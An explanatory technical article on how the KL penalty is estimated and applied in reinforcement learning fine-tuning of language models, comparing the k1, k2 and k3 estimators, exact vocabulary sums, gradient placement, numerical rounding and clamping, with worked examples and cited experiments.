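# Does the sampled KL penalty keep fine-tuned language models near their reference?

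## What the KL penalty is meant to do and how training applies it

Reinforcement learning is one of the standard ways to change how a language model behaves after its initial training. The model writes responses to prompts, a grader scores them, and the training code makes high-scoring responses more likely. Every grader has flaws, and a model trained against one for long enough can end up writing bad text that scores well. Developers therefore often add a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the model from the start of this stage of training. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the KL penalty the most popular restraint of its kind as of 2026.

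Training code cannot compute this divergence exactly, so it uses an estimate from sampled text. Whether the resulting penalty keeps the model near its reference depends on details that look harmless in the code.

### The model, the reference and the objective

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response:

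π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(y_T | x, y₁ … y_{T−1})

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and T is the response's length in tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, written π. The reference model, π_ref, assigns probabilities to the same responses, but its weights stay fixed.

The reward R(x, y) is a number for the whole response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) it comes from a reward model, a second network that has learned to predict which responses people prefer. For mathematics or code it can come from a program that checks the answer. The policy then has to maximize

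E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The penalty coefficient β sets the exchange rate between reward and movement. At β = 0 only the reward counts, while a very large β leaves the policy more or less where it started. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), a study of how different codebases implement the penalty, lists the troubles it should mitigate: drift away from natural language, over-optimization of the reward, and the loss of abilities the model already had.

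### Two directions of divergence

For a single prompt, the divergence in the objective is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The logarithm inside the sum is the log-ratio. It is positive when the policy gives a response a higher probability than the reference does, and negative when the policy gives it a lower one. With natural logarithms, the log-ratio is measured in nats, and a response twice as likely under the policy as under the reference has a log-ratio of 0.69 nats. The average log-ratio under the policy is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models give every response the same probability.

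Swapping the two models changes the KL divergence. The reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), averages over the policy's text, and the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference model's text. Some papers use these names the other way round. Suppose the reference model answers a greeting with "Hello" 50% of the time, "Hi" 49% of the time and "Ahoy" 1% of the time, and two policies have moved away from it.

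| | Hello | Hi | Ahoy | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Policy that has dropped "Hi" | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.62 nats | 1.57 nats |
| Policy that has taken up "Ahoy" | 25% | 25% | 50% | 1.61 nats | 0.64 nats |

Reverse KL heavily penalizes "Ahoy" because the policy now often produces a response that is unlikely under the reference. Forward KL heavily penalizes the disappearance of "Hi", which the reference produces often. In the extreme case of a policy that always answers "Hello", reverse KL is only 0.69 nats, while forward KL is infinite.

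So the usual penalty punishes strange text much more heavily than lost variety. It is also convenient because training already samples responses from the policy, so the code only has to compute their probability under the reference model.

### Why the exact value is out of reach

The sum in the definition runs over every possible response. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that the set of finite strings is infinite, so no general method can add up all the terms for two neural language models. Capping the length still leaves too many terms to add up. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and continuations of 24 tokens, which allows more than 10¹¹² possibilities.

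The problem does break into smaller pieces. Since the probability of a response is a product over tokens, its log-ratio is a sum over tokens, and the divergence becomes

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ Σ_t KL( π(· | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}) ‖ π_ref(· | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}) ) ]

with responses y drawn from the policy. Each term inside the sum compares two distributions over the next token, and a computer can work that out exactly by going through the vocabulary. The outer average is the obstacle. It runs over all the partial responses the policy might write, and only sampling can approximate it. It also ties the tokens together, because an early token decides which later comparisons ever come up.

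The simplest code samples at both levels. In Lambert's example implementation, the policy generates a response, the code sums the log-probabilities that each model assigns to the response's tokens, and the difference between the two sums is the KL estimate.

Ziegler and colleagues steered their sentiment model to a reverse KL of 10 nats. This means the model gave its own continuations, on geometric average, about 22,000 times the probability that the reference model gave them. Spread over 24 tokens, that is 0.4 nats, or a factor of about 1.5, per token.

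### One training step

A step begins with a batch of prompts. The policy samples responses, the grader scores them, and the code must then work out how to change the policy's weights. It cannot trace the effect of a weight through the act of sampling, because picking a token is not a smooth operation. The way around this is the policy gradient, which follows from the identity ∇π = π · ∇log π:

∇E[R] = E[ R(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x) ]

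The factor ∇log π(y | x) is the score function (the name has nothing to do with the grader's score). It is the direction in which to move the weights so that this particular response becomes more likely. Its average over the policy's own samples is zero, since probabilities always sum to one:

E[∇log π] = Σ_y π · ∇log π = ∇ Σ_y π = ∇1 = 0

The code can therefore subtract a baseline, such as the average reward for the prompt, from each response's reward without changing the expected gradient. The difference is called the advantage, and it is positive for responses that score above the baseline and negative for those that score below it. The code multiplies each response's score function by its advantage, averages over the batch, updates the weights slightly and repeats the process.

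The penalty is harder to differentiate than the reward because the policy enters it twice. A change in the weights alters the log-ratio of each response, and it also alters which responses come up. The product rule gives one term for each effect:

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π ] + E[ ∇log π ]

The last term is zero because it is the average of the score function. The remaining expression has the same form as the policy gradient, with the log-ratio in place of the reward. An implementation of the penalty is correct only if its gradient equals this one on average.

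Developers can subtract from the reward β times an estimate of the divergence, so that the penalty acts through the advantage, or they can add the estimate to the loss, which training minimizes, and let the software differentiate it. *A Comedy of Estimators* explains that the two are not interchangeable because automatic differentiation of an estimate in the loss accounts for how the formula changes with the model's parameters, but not for how those parameters affect which text is sampled.

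A penalty in the reward must be treated as a constant during differentiation, which the code ensures with a stop-gradient, written sg. A stop-gradient can also produce the correct gradient when the penalty is in the loss. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, describe the expression sg(log(π/π_ref)) · log π. Its derivative is exactly the product of log-ratio and score function that the penalty requires, although its value does not estimate the divergence.

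All of this assumes on-policy sampling, meaning that the responses come from the current policy. Generating text is slow, so training code often makes several updates from one batch. After the first update, the samples come from a slightly older policy and are off-policy. The standard correction multiplies each sample's contribution by an importance weight w, which is the sample's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it.

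Most early work of this kind used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which multiplies each token's advantage by w but removes the incentive to push w outside a narrow band around 1. PPO also trains a value function, typically a network about as large as the policy, whose reward predictions serve as the baseline. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch this way. The band limits how far the policy moves from the model that generated the latest batch, but small moves can add up over many batches, and only the KL penalty is meant to keep the policy near the reference.

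*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which uses no value function. For each question, the policy generates a group of responses, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The original experiments used 64 responses per question, a KL coefficient of β = 0.04, and one update per batch, which kept training on-policy.

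### Where the penalty came from

Before chatbots existed, control theorists had studied agents that maximize a reward but are penalized for departing from a prior policy, an approach known as KL control. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied it to recurrent networks that had learned from data to write melodies. The reward came from rules of music theory, and the prior was a frozen copy of the network. Hand-written rules capture only part of what makes a melody good, so the researchers used them to correct certain faults and relied on the data for the rest. They also applied the method to strings that encode drug-like molecules.

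Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues next applied the penalty to dialogue in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). They trained chat models on a fixed collection of human conversations, using signals such as the user's sentiment and the length of the chat as rewards. Because the model couldn't try out new replies during training, it could easily overrate replies that the collection hardly covered. The penalty countered this in two ways, corresponding to the two terms of the negative log-ratio, log π_ref − log π. The first term favors replies that are plausible under the prior. The second favors variety and was meant to stop the model from collapsing onto a few stock phrases, though the policy that always answers "Hello" illustrates the limits of that protection.

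Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a large pretrained language model, using a reward model trained on human comparisons. They subtracted β times the log-ratio from the reward and gave three reasons for doing so. The penalty encouraged variety, kept the policy in the region where the reward model was valid, and formed part of the task, since human labelers judged style while the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. Without the penalty, a model rewarded for positive sentiment continued a sentence from a novel with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

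Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, scaled the recipe up to GPT-3 to make InstructGPT. They used PPO with the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference, and put a KL penalty in the reward at every token to limit over-optimization of the reward model. *DeepSeekMath* then moved the penalty from the reward into the loss to keep the advantage calculation simple, which also changed the penalty's gradient.

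*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) kept the penalty in the loss but periodically replaced the reference with the latest policy, because a reasoning model can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps. When the reference is updated this way, a small divergence from it puts no firm limit on the policy's distance from the original model.

Some recent recipes have no such penalty. In the 2026 lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert notes that the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up learning and that the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues tried a small penalty. It made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on β = 0. Most of these systems use tools over many turns, where a mismatch between the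 model that generates the text and the model that learns from it is the more pressing problem. The penalty remains common where the reward comes from a reward model.

### Three separate questions

Training code estimates the KL divergence from a handful of sampled log-ratios, which are a noisy substitute for an average over all possible text. Amini and colleagues note that the plain sampled average can be negative, although the true divergence never is. The common estimators, k1, k2 and k3, differ in how noisy they are and in whether they are correct on average.

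The penalty can fail to pull the model toward its reference even when the estimate of the KL divergence is accurate. Tang and Munos show that an estimate can be right on average while its derivative is wrong on average, and they found losses with this fault in widely used open-source projects. A training run can therefore log an accurate measurement of the divergence while the penalty built from it does nothing to reduce the divergence.

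Keeping a model near its reference does not ensure that it does what its developers want. Ziegler and colleagues ran into an early example when a code change flipped the sign of the reward. That would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so training rewarded the content that labelers rated worst while still keeping the output in natural language. The labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings. While the researchers slept, the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent.

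## Estimating the divergence from sampled text

The simplest way to estimate the reverse KL is to average the log-ratios of text sampled from the policy. This estimate is correct on average but often very noisy. *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post by Schulman (2020), compares it with two alternatives and labels the three k1, k2 and k3, names that are still used. The post evaluates them as measurements, such as a number in a training log, and its conclusions don't necessarily apply to their gradients.

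### Three formulas

For a sample y from the policy, let r = π_ref(y) / π(y). The log-ratio is then −log r, and the estimates are

k1 = −log r

k2 = ½ (log r)²

k3 = r − 1 − log r

The sample can be a single token, given the text before it, or a whole response. An estimate is unbiased if its average over everything the policy might produce equals the true divergence. Its variance is its average squared distance from its mean, and its standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

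k1 is unbiased by definition, because the reverse KL is the average log-ratio. k3 adds r − 1 to k1, and under the policy's own samples r averages one:

E[r] = Σ_y π(y) · π_ref(y)/π(y) = Σ_y π_ref(y) = 1

The extra term therefore averages zero, so k3 is also unbiased. Statisticians call such a term a control variate. It reduces noise if it tends to be high when the original estimate is low. The term r − 1 does this because r is large exactly where the log-ratio is negative.

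Adding any multiple λ(r − 1) would also leave the average unchanged. Schulman noted that the λ that gives the least noisy estimate depends on both distributions and is hard to calculate, and chose λ = 1 because it guarantees that the estimate, k3, is never negative. This holds because the line r − 1 is tangent to the curve log r at r = 1 and the curve bends downward, so log r ≤ r − 1. The estimate is zero only when both models give the sample the same probability.

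k2 is a square, so it can't be negative either, but it is generally biased. Its average is

E[k2] = ½ (Var[k1] + KL²)

which equals the KL divergence only if the variance of k1 happens to be 2·KL − KL². That is nearly true when the models are close. Writing s for the log-ratio, so that r = e^(−s), and expanding the exponential gives

k3 = s²/2 − s³/6 + s⁴/24 − …

The leading term is k2. It is almost as accurate as k3 when the log-ratios are small, because the remaining terms hardly matter, but it can be too high or too low when the log-ratios are large.

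### A two-token example

Suppose the policy chooses between two tokens, giving A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, while the reference gives each 0.5. The true reverse KL is 0.368 nats.

| Estimate | Value on A | Value on B | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0.43 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | 0.11 |
| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | 0.45 |

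k2 is about 23% too low on average, yet it has by far the smallest variance. For a single sample, its typical error is the smallest of the three. More samples reduce the noise but not the bias, and from 47 samples onward the average of k1 has a lower mean squared error than the average of k2.

Tang and Munos saw the same pattern in a test with 100 possible outcomes. They drew random scores for the reference's outcomes, added random noise to get the policy's scores, and compared the averaged estimates with the exact divergence over 100 simulations. With few samples, k2 and k3 had a lower mean squared error than k1. As the sample grew, the error of k2 leveled off because of its bias, while the errors of k1 and k3 kept falling, and k3 generally had the lower error.

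In the two-token example, however, k3 is slightly noisier than k1. The reason is the choice of λ. Amini and colleagues worked out how k1 and r vary together, and from their result the least noisy value is

λ* = ( KL(π‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π) ) / Var[r]

The variance rises symmetrically on either side of λ*. Since k1 corresponds to λ = 0 and k3 to λ = 1, k3 is less noisy than k1 only if λ* is above one half. Here λ* is 0.494, so k3 is slightly noisier. With λ = λ*, the estimate would be exactly 0.368 on both tokens, but the variation doesn't cancel perfectly with real vocabularies.

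### How the noise depends on distance

Schulman tested the estimates on two pairs of normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, using ten million samples for each pair. The means were 0.1 apart in one pair and 1 apart in the other. The table shows each estimate's bias and standard deviation as multiples of the true divergence.

| Estimate | Bias, true KL 0.005 | Std. dev., true KL 0.005 | Bias, true KL 0.5 | Std. dev., true KL 0.5 |
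|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

When the distributions are close, k1 is a noisy estimate of the divergence. For two unit-variance normal distributions with means d apart, the standard deviation of k1 is d but the divergence is only d²/2, so halving d doubles the relative noise. At d = 0.1, k1 needs about 200 times as many samples as k3 for the same precision. At d = 1, k3's advantage is nearly gone, and k2 overestimates the divergence by 25% on average.

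Schulman concluded that k3 appears to be strictly better than k2 because it has a lower standard deviation and no bias. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) objected that no such ranking holds in general, and Schulman's own bell curves support this objection once their means are further apart. Applying the formula for λ* to these curves shows that k3 is less noisy than k1 only when the true divergence is below about 0.63 nats. At 2 nats, the standard deviation is 2 for k1 and about 7 for k3.

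A divergence of 0.63 nats would be large for a single token but small for a whole response. The better formula for measuring divergence therefore depends heavily on whether the code applies it to tokens or responses.

### Why a correct estimate can be negative

The log-ratios average at least zero over everything the policy might write, but their average over a particular sample can be negative. In the two-token example, k1 is negative whenever the policy writes B, which is 10% of the time.

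The log-ratio can also be negative over a whole response. Suppose the policy writes ten tokens, choosing between A and B with the same probabilities each time. The true divergence is then 3.68 nats. About 7% of responses contain three or more Bs, and these have a negative total log-ratio because the reference gives them a higher probability than the policy does.

Averaging over a batch makes negative estimates less common, but they are still frequent when the models are close. If the policy's probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48 instead, the true divergence is 0.0008 nats per token, while each token's log-ratio is about 0.04 or -0.04. More than a quarter of 1,000-token batches then have a negative average.

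The k1 estimate can therefore be negative early in training even when the code is correct. If its average stays clearly below zero as the sample grows, that is a sign of a bug, because the average of k1 over samples from the policy must approach the true divergence, which can't be negative.

k3 gives no such warning. It is non-negative for any two probabilities, wherever the text came from. The documentation for a PyTorch function that computes it, PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, warns that the estimate is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the distribution whose log-probabilities the code passes in as the sampling distribution. On other tokens the result still looks like a divergence, but it estimates neither the reverse nor the forward KL.

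### When k3 fails

The proof that r averages one holds only if the policy can produce everything the reference can. Liu and colleagues give a counterexample in which the policy picks a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and the reference picks one uniformly between 0 and 2. The reference's density is half the policy's wherever the policy samples, so r is always 0.5. The true reverse KL is log 2, or 0.693 nats. k1 gives exactly this on every sample, but k3 always gives 0.5 − 1 + 0.693 = 0.193. The shortfall of 0.5 is the probability that the reference picks a number between 1 and 2, which the policy never does.

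A language model normally gives every token a nonzero probability, so it meets the condition. Top-k and top-p sampling break it by discarding unlikely tokens before choosing one, so the text comes from a narrower distribution than the one the model computed. If the code still uses the model's original log-probabilities, k1 is biased as well.

The variance of k3 can also be infinite. It depends on the average of r², which equals one plus the chi-squared divergence, and that divergence can be infinite even when the KL divergence is modest. Liu and colleagues show that when the policy and reference are both bell curves, k3 has infinite variance if the policy is so narrow that its variance is at most half the reference's.

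They demonstrated the effect with a policy with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a reference with a standard deviation of 1, with means 0.1 apart. The true divergence was 1.134 nats. In four runs of 10,000 samples each, the average of k1 stayed between 1.126 and 1.135. The average of k3 ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, and the sample standard deviation of k3 ranged from 1.5 to 26.7.

k3 is unbiased in this test, yet all four averages were well below the truth. Much of its expected value comes from rare samples on which r is enormous. Most runs contain too few of them and come out low, and a run that does catch an extreme one can come out far too high. The sample standard deviation is no safeguard, because it too is small when the extreme samples are missing.

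The variance of k3 can be effectively infinite when the code applies it to a whole response, because r is then a product over tokens. Strictly, the variance is still finite if the vocabulary is finite, the response length is capped, and the language model gives every token some probability. In the ten-token example, where the true value is 3.68 nats, k1 has a standard deviation of 2.1 nats, while k3 on the whole response has one of about 165.

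Calculating k3 separately for each token and adding up the results fixes this. The sum is also unbiased, because r − 1 averages zero at every position given the text so far, and in the example it brings the standard deviation back to 2.1. The two versions of k3 can give very different values for a single response. If each of 25 tokens has a log-ratio of −0.4, the token values add up to 2.3, but the value for the whole response is about 22,000.

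### Summing over the vocabulary

All of these estimates use only the probability of the sampled token. Amini and colleagues reduce the noise by also using the probabilities of the other tokens in the vocabulary.

Their method first samples a response from the policy as usual. At each position, it takes the text so far as given and calculates the exact KL divergence between the two models' distributions over the next token, including the token that ends the response. It then adds these divergences along the response and averages the totals over M sampled responses:

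estimate = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_t Σ_v π(v | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}) · log( π(v | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}) / π_ref(v | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}) )

Here v runs over the vocabulary, t over the positions and m over the responses. Replacing a random quantity with its average, conditional on known information, is called Rao–Blackwellization. The estimate is unbiased because the average at each position is exact and the preceding text still comes from the policy. It is never negative, because every exact divergence is at least zero. In the ten-token example it gives 3.68 on every response, since the probabilities there don't depend on earlier tokens. In real text they do, so the remaining noise comes from the random sampling of partial responses.

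Amini and colleagues tested the method on a reference model, GPT-2 trained on film reviews, and a copy fine-tuned to write positive reviews. They took 512 prompts of two to eight tokens and sampled 4,000 continuations for each. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a newly trained policy. The table gives the results in nats for one response per prompt.

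| Estimate | Mean, Amini and colleagues | Std. dev. over all prompts | Mean, Re and colleagues | Std. dev. per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 | 0.16 | 6.69 | 3.32 |
| k3 on the whole response | 6.28 | 2.54 | 6.47 | 35.67 |
| Whole response, with λ fitted to samples | 6.76 | 0.16 | 6.36 | 11.44 |
| Exact sum at each position | 6.76 | 0.11 | 6.69 | 2.05 |

The two columns of standard deviations differ mostly because one is for averages over 512 prompts. Averaging over that many prompts divides the standard deviation by about 23, which turns 3.32 into 0.15. Using the exact sum instead of k1 reduced the variance by about half in the original experiment and by about 60% in the repetition.

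k3 on the whole response did badly both times. The worst samples were often negative reviews, which the reference still found likely and the fine-tuned model did not. Amini and colleagues attribute the low mean to numerical instability in calculating r. The bell-curve runs suggest that undersampling of extreme values could also contribute, since it produces the same shortfall without any rounding error. Fitting λ didn't help either, perhaps because a fit on limited samples has the same blind spot.

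Amini and colleagues also claimed to prove that the exact sum never has a higher variance than k1. Re and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the original paper, found a counterexample. In it, the policy writes "ax" or "bx", each half the time. The reference writes "ax" and "bx" a quarter of the time each, and "bz" the other half. The policy is twice as likely as the reference to write either "ax" or "bx", so k1 always gives the true divergence, log 2, while the exact sum varies between samples.

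The exact sum gives 0.144 at the first position. If the first token is "a", both models always continue with "x", so the total stays at 0.144. If it is "b", the policy always continues with "x" but the reference does so only a third of the time, which adds log 3 and brings the total to 1.242. The two totals still average 0.693, but the estimate is now noisy. In k1, the random error at the first token exactly cancels the variation at the second, but the exact sum removes only the first error, so the variation at the second token remains.

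In practice, k1 seems rarely to be less noisy than the exact sum. Re and colleagues compared the two estimates on eight sets of 512 prompts, using policies and references from three model families. The exact sum had the lower variance overall in every set, though k1 was less noisy on 1.5% of the individual prompts. These exceptions were concentrated in the Tülu-3 models, where k1 was less noisy on 12.3% of prompts.

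The exact sum helps most when the two models are close, which is where k1 is weakest. With responses of up to 256 tokens, the exact sum's variance was 86% of k1's for the GPT-2 pair, 77% for Tülu-3 and 32% for Gemma-2. Between successive training rounds of Gemma-2, where the models were very close, it was only 6% to 11%, which is equivalent to using k1 with 9 to 17 times as many samples.

### What the exact sum costs

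The extra arithmetic is small. To sample a token, the policy must already multiply its internal state, a vector of perhaps thousands of numbers, by a weight vector for every token in the vocabulary. Amini and colleagues point out that adding a few operations per vocabulary entry doesn't change how the total amount of computation grows.

Memory is the bigger obstacle. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) notes that the exact sum requires both models' outputs for the entire vocabulary at each token, whereas a sampled estimate needs constant memory per token. For a million tokens of text and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, storing both models' outputs as four-byte numbers takes about 400 gigabytes. Storing only the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens takes 8 megabytes.

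The code doesn't have to hold everything in memory at once. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a method that processes the text in chunks, keeps only the finished divergences and a few normalizing constants, and recalculates the large arrays when it needs gradients. The report uses this method to train a student model to match a teacher, which involves the same reverse KL. Computing the full sum took roughly as long as the report's version based on sampled tokens.

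It is less clear whether a lower-variance estimate improves training. Amini and colleagues derived a matching gradient estimate and found that runs using it varied less. They trained 18 models with it and 18 with the ordinary sampled gradient, at various penalty strengths. Of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and divergence, 76% came from the new method. In a different setting, *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports no measurable gain from the Rao–Blackwellized estimate to justify its added complexity.

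### Rounding when the models are nearly identical

The true divergence is usually zero at the start of training, and for a while afterward it can be so small that rounding errors exceed it. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026) traces how these errors affect each formula.

k1 and k2 need the difference between two log-probabilities. If the computer rounds both to the same value, a small but real difference disappears. k3 has a further problem, since it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, r − 1 and log r. Suppose r is 1.0001. The correct k3 is about 0.000000005, but ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can be off by up to 0.00000006 just in storing r. The computed value can be several times too large, or even negative despite the proof that k3 never is. Formats with fewer bits make matters worse.

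The exact sum is also sensitive to small errors in its terms for individual tokens. These terms have mixed signs and nearly cancel, so the errors can exceed the total. Amos therefore adds π_ref − π to each term. The additions sum to zero over the vocabulary and turn each term into the token's probability times k3, which cannot be negative. When the log-ratio s is small, the code calculates k3 from its series, which begins with s²/2, to avoid subtracting nearly equal numbers.

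Amos cautions that some of these replacements overflow when the distributions are far apart, so code needs to switch back to the standard formulas in those cases. The tests cover only the arithmetic and do not measure how much the errors matter in a full training run, where the gradient from the reward may be far larger.

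## Adding the penalty to the reward

The older way to apply the penalty is to subtract it from the reward, as InstructGPT did and most PPO code still does. This gives the correct gradient with k1, but with k2 or k3 it can push the policy away from the reference, even though k3 is also an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence.

### The two parts of the gradient

Let k(y) be any estimate that the code calculates from a sampled response y. The product rule splits the gradient of its average in the same way as it split the gradient of the KL divergence itself:

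∇E[k] = Σ_y π(y) · ∇k(y) + Σ_y k(y) · ∇π(y) = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇log π]

The first term, E[∇k], is the pathwise part, which comes from differentiating the estimate with the samples held fixed. The second, E[k · ∇log π], is the score-function part, which comes from the change in what the policy samples, with each estimate's value held fixed.

A penalty in the reward supplies only the score-function part. The code treats the penalty as a constant, so ∇k never enters the calculation. For k1 this does no harm, because its pathwise part is just the average of the score function, which is zero. The score-function part is therefore the whole gradient:

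E[k1 · ∇log π] = ∇KL(π‖π_ref)

Liu and colleagues describe the resulting force as linear, since the push on a response grows in proportion to its log-ratio.

For k3 the pathwise part does not vanish. Writing k3 as k1 + (r − 1), with r = π_ref/π as before, gives

E[k3 · ∇log π] = E[k1 · ∇log π] + E[r · ∇log π] − E[∇log π]

The last term is zero again. In the middle term, r cancels the policy's probability and leaves the reference's:

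E[r · ∇log π] = Σ_y π_ref(y) · ∇log π(y) = −∇KL(π_ref‖π)

The second equality holds because the policy enters the forward KL only through −Σ π_ref · log π. Putting the pieces together,

E[k3 · ∇log π] = ∇KL(π‖π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref‖π)

The control variate r − 1 averages zero, so it does not bias a measurement of the KL. When k3 is in the reward, the code multiplies r − 1 by the score function, and the product does not average zero. Training therefore lowers the reverse KL but raises the forward KL.

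The same thing happens when the code calculates k3 for each token and adds up the results. *A Comedy of Estimators* shows that the product of the ratio r at one position and the score function at any other position averages to zero, so only the terms that take both from the same position remain. These terms add up to the wrong-signed gradient of the forward KL at each position, given the text the policy has written so far.

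When the policy is close to the reference, the two divergences and their gradients are nearly equal, so putting k3 in the reward has almost no effect. Further from the reference, the gradients differ, and either can be larger.

### Which way each penalty pushes

In the two-token example, the policy gives A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference gives each 0.5. Let θ be the log-odds of A, log(π(A)/π(B)). Raising θ makes A more likely, and the score function is 0.1 on A and −0.9 on B. For any penalty k, the score-function part is then

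0.9 · 0.1 · k(A) − 0.1 · 0.9 · k(B) = 0.09 · (k(A) − k(B))

Training moves against the gradient of a penalty, so a positive gradient lowers θ and brings the policy back towards the reference, and a negative one moves it further away. The true gradient of the reverse KL is 0.09 · (0.588 + 1.609), or +0.198.

| Penalty in the reward | Value on A | Value on B | Average | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
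| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | +0.198 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | −0.101 |
| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | −0.202 |
| Absolute value of k1 | 0.588 | 1.609 | 0.690 | −0.092 |

Only k1 pulls the policy back. The value for k3 agrees with the formula above, since the gradient of the forward KL in this example is +0.400, and 0.198 − 0.400 = −0.202. A training log would show the same average for k1 and k3, even though the k1 run moves towards the reference and the k3 run moves away from it.

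The column for B shows why. The policy already writes B too rarely, at 10% instead of 50%. k2, k3 and the absolute value all penalize B more than A, so training makes B even rarer. These formulas measure how far a token's probability has moved, but not whether it rose or fell. A penalty added to the reward needs that direction because it can only make the sampled token more or less likely.

k1 keeps it. Its value on B is negative, and subtracting a negative penalty adds to the reward, so the policy receives a bonus whenever it writes the token it has been neglecting. Most of the restoring force comes from this bonus. B contributes 0.145 of the total gradient of 0.198, although the policy samples it only one time in ten.

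Overused tokens must get larger penalties than underused ones, but the penalties on underused tokens don't have to be negative. Adding the same constant to every penalty leaves the average gradient unchanged, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline from the reward does. If the code added 1.609 to k1, the penalties would be 2.197 on A and zero on B, and the average gradient would still be +0.198.

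The penalty becomes a bonus when the policy assigns a text lower probability than the reference does. These bonuses can't outweigh the penalties on average if the text is sampled from the policy, because the average of k1 is then the KL divergence, which is never negative. The average can be negative if the text comes from a different distribution, such as one narrowed by top-k sampling.

### When the wrong formulas still help

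k2 and k3 don't always push the wrong way. Suppose the two models trade places, so that the reference writes B 10% of the time and the policy writes it 50% of the time. The policy has now taken up a token that the reference seldom uses. With respect to the log-odds of B, a positive gradient again means a return to the reference, and the true value is +0.549. In the reward, k1 gives all of it. k2 gives +0.281, the absolute value of k1 gives +0.255, and k3 gives +0.149.

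All four penalties now work, though three are too weak. The overused token's log-ratio is the larger in magnitude this time, 1.609 against −0.588, so even a formula that ignores the sign penalizes that token more.

This makes k3 in the reward hard to diagnose from a few samples. It can discourage odd new phrases while speeding up the loss of ordinary ones. *A Comedy of Estimators* tested gradient estimates on sequences of zeros and ones, where the exact gradient can be computed. Across 200 trials of 1,000 sampled sequences each, the estimates had low bias with k1 in the reward, but high bias and high variance with k3. In the same study, language-model training collapsed with k3 in the reward.

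### Clamping k1 at zero

Some code keeps k1 but replaces its negative values with zero. In the two-token example, this leaves the penalty on A at 0.588 but removes the bonus on B. The change looks harmless because a divergence can't be negative.

The recorded average rises from 0.368 to 0.9 · 0.588 = 0.529, while the restoring gradient falls from 0.198 to 0.09 · 0.588 = 0.053. The logged penalty is therefore 44% larger than the true divergence, and the pull towards the reference is almost three quarters weaker. The gradient still points in the right direction because A's penalty is larger than B's.

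Clamping distorts the logged KL more when the policy is close to the reference. If the policy's probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48 and the reference's are both 0.5, the true divergence is 0.0008 nats per token, but the clamped average is about 0.020, roughly 25 times as much. The gradient pulling the policy back toward the reference is about half of what it should be. Early in training, clamping can therefore make a policy that has barely moved look as if it has drifted.

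Clamping was the standard setting in AlpacaFarm, a 2023 framework for testing methods that learn from human feedback. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, explain that the clamp prevents negative values and reduces variance but introduces bias. They compared it with several other penalties in the reward, all with β = 0.02. They trained LLaMA 7B as the policy, using PPO and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. These matrices had about 0.2% as many parameters as the full model.

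For each version, they did three runs and compared the model's answers to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. A pool of language models judged the answers in place of people. The table gives the share of comparisons the model won after 100 training steps.

| Penalty in the reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| k1 | 46.7% |
| k1 clamped at zero | 47.5% |
| k2 | 47.1% |
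| k3 | 49.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 49.8% |
| None | 48.2% |

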